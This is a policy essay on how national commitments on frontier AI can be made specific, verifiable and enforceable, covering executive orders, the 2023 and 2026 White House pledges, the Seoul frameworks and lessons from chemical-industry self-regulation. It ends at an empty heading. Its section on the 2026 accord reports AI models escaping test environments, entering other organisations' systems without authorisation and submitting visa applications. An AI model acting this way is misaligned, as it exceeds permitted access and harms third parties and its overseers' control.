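# Making national commitments on frontier AI specific, verifiable and enforceable

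## What national commitments on frontier AI are and when they bind

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces. The UK government's guidance *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so a model stops qualifying as better ones arrive. Laws and pledges also differ in which models they cover. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (July 2023) applied their model-specific promises only to models more powerful overall than the best one the companies already had. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial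 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the US National Security Agency decides which models count, with the help of a classified test of their ability in cyber operations.

Governments seek promises about frontier AI models because the companies that decide on release would not bear most of the harm from a bad decision. The 2023 commitments name dangers such as models that make biological or chemical weapons easier to build, that find and exploit software flaws, or that copy themselves. Ordinary product law usually acts after a sale, which may be too late. As the UK government pointed out, a model can do damage before anyone can buy it, if it leaks, if someone steals it or if the company uses it internally. Until release, the company also holds most of the evidence about what the model can do. But governments also want the technology for growth and defence. President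 Trump's order opens with a refusal to burden the industry with heavy regulation, and British officials wanted any safety measures to be proportionate. Because governments want both protection and the technology, they have often asked for promises instead of imposing rules.

### Who promises what to whom

A national commitment on frontier AI is a promise that a government makes, obtains from companies, or writes into law. Readers who mistake one kind for another can think a commitment is much stronger than it is.

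Some commitments are promises that companies make to governments, such as the 2023 White House commitments and the accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A government that receives such a promise is free to press the company on it or to lose interest. The 2023 companies meant their promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the 2026 accord leaves room for later laws.

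Governments also make commitments to their own public, and how binding these are depends largely on their legal form. A guideline binds nobody. The UK government described its 2023 document as a "potential menu" and said it was not policy that anyone had to enact. An executive order binds the agencies under the president. In Order 14409, Trump gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. He specified that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing, and he included the usual clause that nobody can go to court to enforce the order. The next president can revoke it with a signature, and its own preamble celebrates the removal of constraints that the previous administration had placed on AI developers. A statute can bind the companies themselves, courts apply it, and only a legislature can repeal it.

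States also make promises to each other. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November, and to open a channel for communication about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found that the Chinese government's one-page statement gave little detail. In the published points, neither government promised to do or refrain from doing anything with any particular model.

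A single instrument can combine two of these relations, as Order 14409 does. Agencies had a duty to design a framework that lets the government access a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Companies have no duty under the order to use that framework, so the order does not create a mandatory 30-day review before release.

### Specific, verifiable, enforceable

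A commitment is *specific* if it states who must do what, by when, and to what standard, so that an outsider can tell what would break it. For example, a company could commit to giving the national testing institute 30 days' access to any new model before releasing it. The 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" is not specific, because no budget or staffing level, however low, would clearly breach it.

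A commitment is *verifiable* if someone other than the party that made it can check it, using evidence beyond that party's own assertions. For example, a company might commit to publishing its safety framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by 1 March. Anyone can check on 2 March whether it has done so. If the company commits to running every test in the framework on the models its own staff use, outsiders cannot check this unless they can see the models or the test records. The UK government advised companies to define their risk thresholds so that several observers "with access to the same information" would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Specific wording can help observers agree, but it does not give those outside the company the information they need for verification.

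A commitment is *enforceable* if a named body has the power to impose a consequence for breaking it. An example is "The regulator may fine any developer that releases a covered model without filing its test results." "Signatories regard themselves as morally bound to file their test results" is not enforceable, because journalists may embarrass a company that breaks the promise and customers may leave it, but nobody has the job of penalising it. Unenforceable promises can still change behaviour, and whether the voluntary ones have done so is an empirical question.

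A real commitment may have only some of these properties. In 2023, companies promised that only people whose jobs required it would have access to the unreleased weights of covered models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief would need to copy). This promise is fairly precise, but the access records that would show a breach belong to the company. The companies also promised to publish a report on their safety evaluations with each significant new public release within scope. Anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but the commitments name no body to act if one has not. It can also be unclear whether a report is due, because the promise covers only models "overall more powerful" than the company's previous best, and the text doesn't specify who decides that.

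A rule can also be enforceable even if it is vague. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and American courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase covers.

Agencies designed a testing framework under Order 14409. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it to the public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A specific commitment is one that outsiders can use to identify a breach. However precisely the framework was drafted, outsiders could not compare a company's conduct with it while it was unpublished.

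The criteria are logically independent, but in practice they depend on one another. A regulator with the power to fine still needs evidence of a breach, and that evidence proves little until someone has settled what the rule requires.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international relations met a similar problem long before frontier AI. Many treaties are binding in form and empty in content, while some documents that bind nobody contain detailed rules. To describe such cases, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, score an arrangement on three dimensions:

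- *Obligation*: how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that their conduct is open to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of law.
- *Precision*: how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
- *Delegation*: how much authority third parties have to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Each dimension is a scale and can vary independently of the others. Rating each one high or low gives eight types. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. Arrangements such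 as the balance of power are low on all three.

"Specific" corresponds closely to precision. Rules get the lowest grade for precision when they are so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. "Enforceable" draws on both obligation and delegation, and requires more than either. Abbott and colleagues left coercive enforcement out of their definition of legalization because almost no international institution has it. They also left out actual compliance, so that researchers could study whether legalization improves compliance without assuming the answer. The same distinction is useful for AI, because a commitment can meet all three criteria and still be ineffective.

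The scheme has no separate dimension for verifiability. Monitoring counts only as one sign of delegation, and a fairly weak one. That was adequate when states could often check on each other without permission. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, watched each other's missile forces by satellite under arms control treaties that Abbott and colleagues score as low on delegation. Satellites may find a data centre, but they cannot show what a model inside it can do or which tests its developer ran. Checking a promise about a model usually requires giving someone access, which is reason enough to treat verification separately.

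The scheme also leaves room for flexible commitments, since it does not imply that more legalization is always better. A precise rule can even be less strict than a vague one. If drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean 40, a sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them more than a limit of 55. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, which can solve some problems better than hard ones. In AI there is also a technical reason to prefer them. British officials warned in 2023 that the science of testing models was too young to yield a fixed set of observations that would reliably detect every risk already identified. A rule that specifies one year's tests may therefore require the wrong tests the next year.

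This is a good argument against fixing technical detail in law, but a weaker one for leaving the detail to the companies. Vague standards work in antitrust because courts and agencies decide what they mean. Abbott and colleagues observe that where such institutions are underdeveloped, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. A company that has promised "robust" testing, for example, decides for itself what "robust" means if no outside body does. Flexible wording is easier to defend when someone other than the company decides what it requires in a given case.

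Soft arrangements can also become stricter over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer consisted largely of general statements and even exhortations. Two years later, states added the far more precise Montreal Protocol, and a procedure for dealing with non-compliance followed. Even the Vienna Convention was a binding treaty, however, which matters to anyone citing the ozone treaties as a model for AI.

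### Current instruments

Governments often adopt a law some time before its obligations apply or can be enforced. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier models, began to apply a year later, and the European Commission's power to fine the providers of those models a year after that. New York's statute on frontier models takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

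| Instrument | Date | Legal form | Addressed to | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States:** Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Executive order | Federal agencies | Yes, for agencies; voluntary for developers |
| **United States:** White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary accord | Six signatory companies | Signed; not legally binding |
| **California:** Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | September 2025 | State statute | Frontier developers | Yes, since January 2026 |
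| **New York:** RAISE Act | December 2025 | State statute | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| **European Union:** AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | EU regulation | Model providers | Yes, applicable since August 2025 |
| **European Union:** General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary code | Providers that sign | Open for signature; not binding in itself |
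| **United Kingdom:** *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | October 2023 | Guidance | Frontier AI organisations | Published; not binding |
| **South Korea:** AI Basic Act | January 2025 | Statute | Companies that develop AI or use it in products and services | Yes, since January 2026 |
| **Japan:** AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Statute | Chiefly the government; also businesses and researchers | Yes, fully since September 2025 |
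| **China:** Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | Administrative rules | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Yes, since August 2023 |
| **India:** AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Guidelines | Ministries, regulators and industry | Published; not binding |

A national AI law does not necessarily bind companies or target frontier models. Japan's statute mainly sets up the government's own system for promoting and steering AI. China's measures bind companies, but they cover generative services offered to the public, whether or not the model is near the frontier, and exclude models that a company uses only internally. South Korea's act also covers the AI business in general. The laws in the table written specifically for frontier developers come from two American states. The law firm Pillsbury places them in a wider dispute between the federal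 government and the states over who should regulate AI, in which a draft bill in Congress would have temporarily set aside some state AI laws. Even a state law that is specific, verifiable and enforceable can therefore depend on which level of government wins that dispute.

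## What voluntary commitments have changed

Critics say that the voluntary promises governments have obtained from frontier AI companies since 2023 have done little to make models safer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a mild version of the complaint, concluding that work on responsible AI is growing but is not keeping pace with deployment. To test the complaint, researchers have to find out whether companies kept their promises and whether they would have acted the same way without them. They know a fair amount about the first question and very little about the second.

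### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far of the 2023 White House commitments. It scores all 16 signatories, of which seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments do not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

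| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find dangerous abilities and flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Securing unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking or tracing AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
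| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on model weight security, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for that commitment was 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points, so a single judgement can noticeably change the average. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the zeros in their text but give it all three points in a chart. Counting those points would raise the average to 23%.

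The 92% score for watermarking is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and the researchers gave them the points by default. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The indicator on insider threats shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", matching the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers scored only whether a company had such a programme for its main model. They read each company's documents and asked an AI search tool what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might count. Anthropic got a point because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Adobe got zero because the researchers found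 nothing relevant, and Amazon got zero because they found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models.

Amazon scored zero because the researchers found no publication linking the monitoring of staff for data theft to Nova. As one of the world's largest cloud providers, it may well do such monitoring. Anthropic got its point because a company document refers to a programme, but nobody checked whether the programme works or is "robust".

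Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security practices private. The 52% therefore measures disclosure. Actual compliance could be higher or lower, because some companies do more than they publish and others do less than they say.

Press reports offer some evidence that companies do less than they say. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming in the study. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

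Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, also told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI both points for bounties. OpenAI may have widened the scheme between the two assessments, or the assessors may have interpreted a vague promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought that even a bounty with many exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

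### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Even perfect compliance would not show that the commitments had changed anything. The change a commitment causes, called *additionality*, is the difference between what a company does after signing (Y₁) and what it would have done over the same period without signing (Y₀), or Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe Y₀, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from similar companies that did not sign.

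All 16 companies, for example, published information about what their models can do, as promised. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies need to describe their products to attract customers. The indicator raises every company's score but probably doesn't reflect any change caused by the commitments. Sharing information with the government is more likely to reflect such a change, because customers were not obviously asking for it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models.

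A study of additionality would need to measure conduct in the same way for companies that signed and companies that did not, both before and after the commitment. Researchers could then compare the two changes:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

Suppose signatories went from running 40% of a list of safety tests to 70%, while comparable non-signatories went from 40% to 60%. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points, but the estimated effect of signing is 10 points, because the other companies improved by 20 points without signing.

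The White House commitments provide almost none of the data needed to tell whether signing changed companies' conduct. Wang and colleagues had no scores for the companies from before July 2023. The leading American developers of the time all signed together, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. Companies that were already careful may also have been more willing to sign. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If companies that did not sign copied their rivals' new practices, comparing them with signatories would understate the effect of signing.

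Governments could avoid some of these problems with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done six months after they make a commitment. If companies also answered the same questions on the day they signed, their answers would supply the missing baseline. For the September 2026 accord, the baseline is whatever the six signatories were already doing that month, which will become harder to reconstruct over time.

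### The chemical industry's experience

Researchers have studied additionality in the chemical industry, which adopted a large voluntary programme in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices, and made adoption a condition of membership. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but chose by how much. They also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

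King and Lenox had data of a kind that AI researchers lack. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports of toxic releases from factories above a certain size, whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of plant in each year, they estimated the emissions expected for a given size, then measured how far each plant was above or below the estimate. This let them compare how well firms controlled pollution without penalising those that ran large plants or made dirtier products.

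Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. But they found no evidence that it had helped members improve.

The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. Because members' pollution also fell after 1990, someone who looked only at members might have credited the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might still have worked by turning public attention towards the firms outside it.

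*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, was less favourable. Firms that join a programme differ from firms that stay out, so the study used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not affect its pollution in any other way. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year at the time.

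King and Lenox had suggested why membership might make firms worse. If outsiders cannot tell members apart, a firm can join, benefit from the programme's reputation and relax its efforts.

The 2023 White House commitments also let companies sign without following through, because the targets were loose, companies assessed their own compliance, and there were no penalties. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, as chemical companies did, so each can benefit from promises that others keep.

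In other respects frontier AI looks more like nuclear power, which King and Lenox use as a contrast. American nuclear operators set up an institute to police themselves, and the scholar Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It covered few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could back it up by closing plants. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and the White House commitments had no such regulator to back them up.

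The harms also differ, because toxic releases are frequent and can be counted, whereas the gravest harms people fear from frontier AI are rare or have not yet happened. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to be a good measure of a firm's performance, and they acknowledged that members might have done better on parts of the codes the study did not cover. A company also has more reason to prevent an explosion for its own sake than to cut routine emissions. The pollution results are therefore good evidence that a voluntary programme can look successful without having any effect, but weaker evidence about how AI companies will handle catastrophic risks.

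Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for his own Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. They could do that research only because the law already required factories to report their emissions.

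### The Seoul frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific set of promises, and four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep risks below its thresholds.

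Twelve of the 20 companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published other documents about their AI governance, and some counts treat them as having failed to publish a policy too. METR had listed the same six in March 2025, so none of the companies that missed the deadline published a policy later that year.

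The timing of these documents is the best available evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what companies did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the summit. The other nine came afterwards, some in the week of the deadline, and that clustering is hard to explain without the commitment.

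It is less clear how much of the total to credit to Seoul. None of the three Chinese companies that signed had published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which did not sign, so conditions in China may explain the missing frameworks better than whether a company signed. Companies that sell in Europe also had another reason to write a framework, because they knew that the EU's rules for general-purpose models would soon apply.

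Some of the frameworks also lack central parts of what the signatories promised. METR's updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and nine set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards fall short. Only eight of the 20 signatories had published a framework with both.

Independent assessors have given the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave little credit for tentative wording such as "may consider". Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

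The researchers acknowledge that those percentages depend on a demanding standard that AI companies have had little time to meet. They therefore also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that their competitors have already made. The gap was widest in risk governance, which includes audits and who can overrule a release decision. Other industries have long experience with these, so a lack of technical knowledge is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

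The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a broader method in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on their policies, research and reported conduct up to June 2026. The table shows both sets of results for companies that signed at Seoul and appear in the index.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute |
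|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework | D− |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

Z.ai had not published a framework but received a D−, because the graders gave it some credit for China's regulatory environment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute that did the grading has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues produced their ranking, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

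Some of the most important evidence comes from changes in the companies' published texts, which don't depend on anyone's grading. In February 2025 xAI said it would have outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had illustrated one threshold with a model that doubled the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. In the next version it referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which outsiders would find much harder to check. It also added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors' models.

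According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also diluted or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, in the third major version of its policy, and explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues accept that a revision may reflect something a company has learned, but they found that other companies often gave no explanation when they weakened their wording. Frequent revision also makes it hard to hold a company to its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

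Companies sometimes restrict a model they consider dangerous. The institute gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Frameworks are meant to lead to such restrictions, but companies also want to protect their reputations and limit their legal liability, so the case is weak evidence of the Seoul promise's effect.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also promised at Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, with proposals to come before the Paris summit. In November 2024 the international network of government AI safety institutes met and, as Wang and colleagues describe, set out six principles for risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. Such principles can improve a test, but they do not define which results should stop a release. The Paris summit ended without agreed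 thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign its declaration. Later rules have mostly left the thresholds to companies. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories define their own measurable levels of risk, and California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

### From promises to laws

Supporters of voluntary commitments can accept much of this evidence and still argue that the commitments were worth making. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that they were a good first step because governments could obtain them faster than legislation and see how possible policies worked in practice. Legislators would have struggled to require safety frameworks in 2022, when no company had written one and nobody knew what a reasonable one would contain. Voluntary commitments can also outlast the politicians who obtain them. President Biden's executive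 order on AI was revoked within days of his leaving office, but the commitments his administration had secured from companies remained in place.

The text of the laws supports this argument. METR prints passages from the voluntary frameworks beside California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and they clearly overlap. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which closely resembles what companies had promised at Seoul. Voluntary testing arrangements may also have influenced government policy. By the end of 2024 Anthropic was giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, so officials who designed the 2026 framework for early government access had a working example, although only two of the 16 White House signatories had made such agreements.

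Governments deserve only part of the credit for the frameworks, however. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, eight months before Seoul. The eight White House commitments had not included one. The Seoul promise helped spread an existing practice from three companies to twelve, and legislators then made it compulsory for some of them. Legislators might have copied the first three frameworks without a summit, but it was harder for the industry to call the practice unworkable once a dozen companies had adopted it.

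Legal deadlines have also prompted companies to do more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

A law built on companies' own promises can have the same weaknesses as those promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has said it "may" commission outside tests can commission none without breaking its word. The prospect of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues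 scored the voluntary policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic removed the unilateral pause pledge from the voluntary policy.

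## The 2026 White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six frontier AI companies signed the latest commitment that the White House has obtained from such companies. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", in line with his order that day for federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The text fits on one page, with the signatures on a second, so a reader can ask of each promise who must do what, what evidence would show that they had done it, what would count as failure and what would follow.

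### How six companies came to sign

In the months before the signing, three of the six companies disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also reported testing incidents. The incident that did most to start the political argument was a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before that hack.

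The midterm elections were five weeks away, and the public was uneasy about AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Some executives had also called for a slower pace, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal. Trump, who compared the document to a constitution, met the executives over a private lunch and then took questions on the White House driveway for half an hour while they stood behind him.

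Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Both names refer to the same signatory, called xAI here. xAI is the only one of the six that had not signed the 2023 White House commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but did not sign the accord.

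### Internal controls and the team that checks them

The accord's four layers resemble the way large American companies check their financial accounts. Managers run controls, an internal team tests them, an outside firm examines them, and independent directors oversee the process. This works for listed companies largely because the law requires common accounting standards, an oversight board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The AI companies adopted the same structure without those legal supports.

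Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how closely their behaviour matches what the developer intends. The controls apply during training as well as deployment. This improves on promises that start at release, because the recent incidents happened in testing. The controls cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

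It is unclear what would break the promise to monitor. A company that ran one automated check of a model's knowledge of pathogens would have a biosecurity control, and no outsider could show that the control was not "robust". None of the four clauses defines a frontier model, so a company also decides which of its models need controls. The company holds the evidence, which consists of monitoring logs and test results.

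Outsiders have a better chance of checking compliance with the wording on hacking, because the owner of a system that a model breaks into may notice. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

Whether an incident like that breaks the accord depends on how one reads the clause. On a strict reading, the companies promised that their models would not enter systems in unintended ways, so a single case after the signing is a breach. On a looser reading, they promised to have controls meant to prevent this, so a company with serious controls has kept its word even if a model gets past them. The looser reading fits the wording better, since the companies promised to "implement" controls "to ensure" the result. On that reading, an incident is only a reason to examine the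 controls, which outsiders cannot do.

The accord attaches no consequence to either kind of failure. The visa incident did prompt the first "action" of a new White House task force. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The four layers contain no duty to report incidents to the government.

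Each company must also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that problems are fixed. A written mandate, a staff list and a log of problems found and fixed would show that it had done so. A company with no team would clearly be in breach, but a team of two people with no access to the newest model would be harder to judge, because the clause sets no minimum size and gives the team no power to delay a release. The 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams was even looser, because it gave those teams a less definite job.

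The team checks that controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with chemical weapons, and the filter does so, it is operating as intended, whether or not 90% is good enough. Auditors of financial controls also check whether a control is well designed, but the accord's wording covers only whether it operates as intended.

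### The outside auditor and the board

The outside check has the same limit. Each company promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are operating as intended. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company whose controls operate as intended but are far too weak.

A company that appointed nobody would plainly breach the clause. A signed contract would show that it had appointed someone, and a report would show that the auditor had done some work. But the clause leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor and gives the auditor no right to see particular records or models. It also does not say how often audits must happen. The companies promised "assessments" in the plural, so a single audit would seem too few, but one every five years would fit the wording.

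No clause obliges a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public would have to base that confidence on knowing that an audit had happened, without knowing its result.

Each company must designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that problems get fixed. Outsiders can check part of this fairly easily, because listed companies routinely disclose their board committees and who sits on them. A company would be in breach if it had no such committee or, on any ordinary meaning of "independent", if it filled the committee with its own executives.

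The accord does not define independence, and formal independence may mean little where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors on its committee would owe their seats to him. Whether the company is named as xAI or SpaceX also affects which board has to act. The White House's list points to the board of SpaceX, which also oversees rockets and satellites.

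Suppose an auditor tells the committee that a company's controls against hacking do not work, and the committee lets the company release its next model without fixing them. The company has broken its promise, since the committee was supposed to ensure a remedy. But only the auditor and the company's own staff and directors know about the breach, and the accord does not require any of them to tell anyone else.

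In the remaining two passages, the companies agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices, but set no date for the first meeting or the first standard. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which does not commit any of them to support a particular law.

### The dates agreed in December

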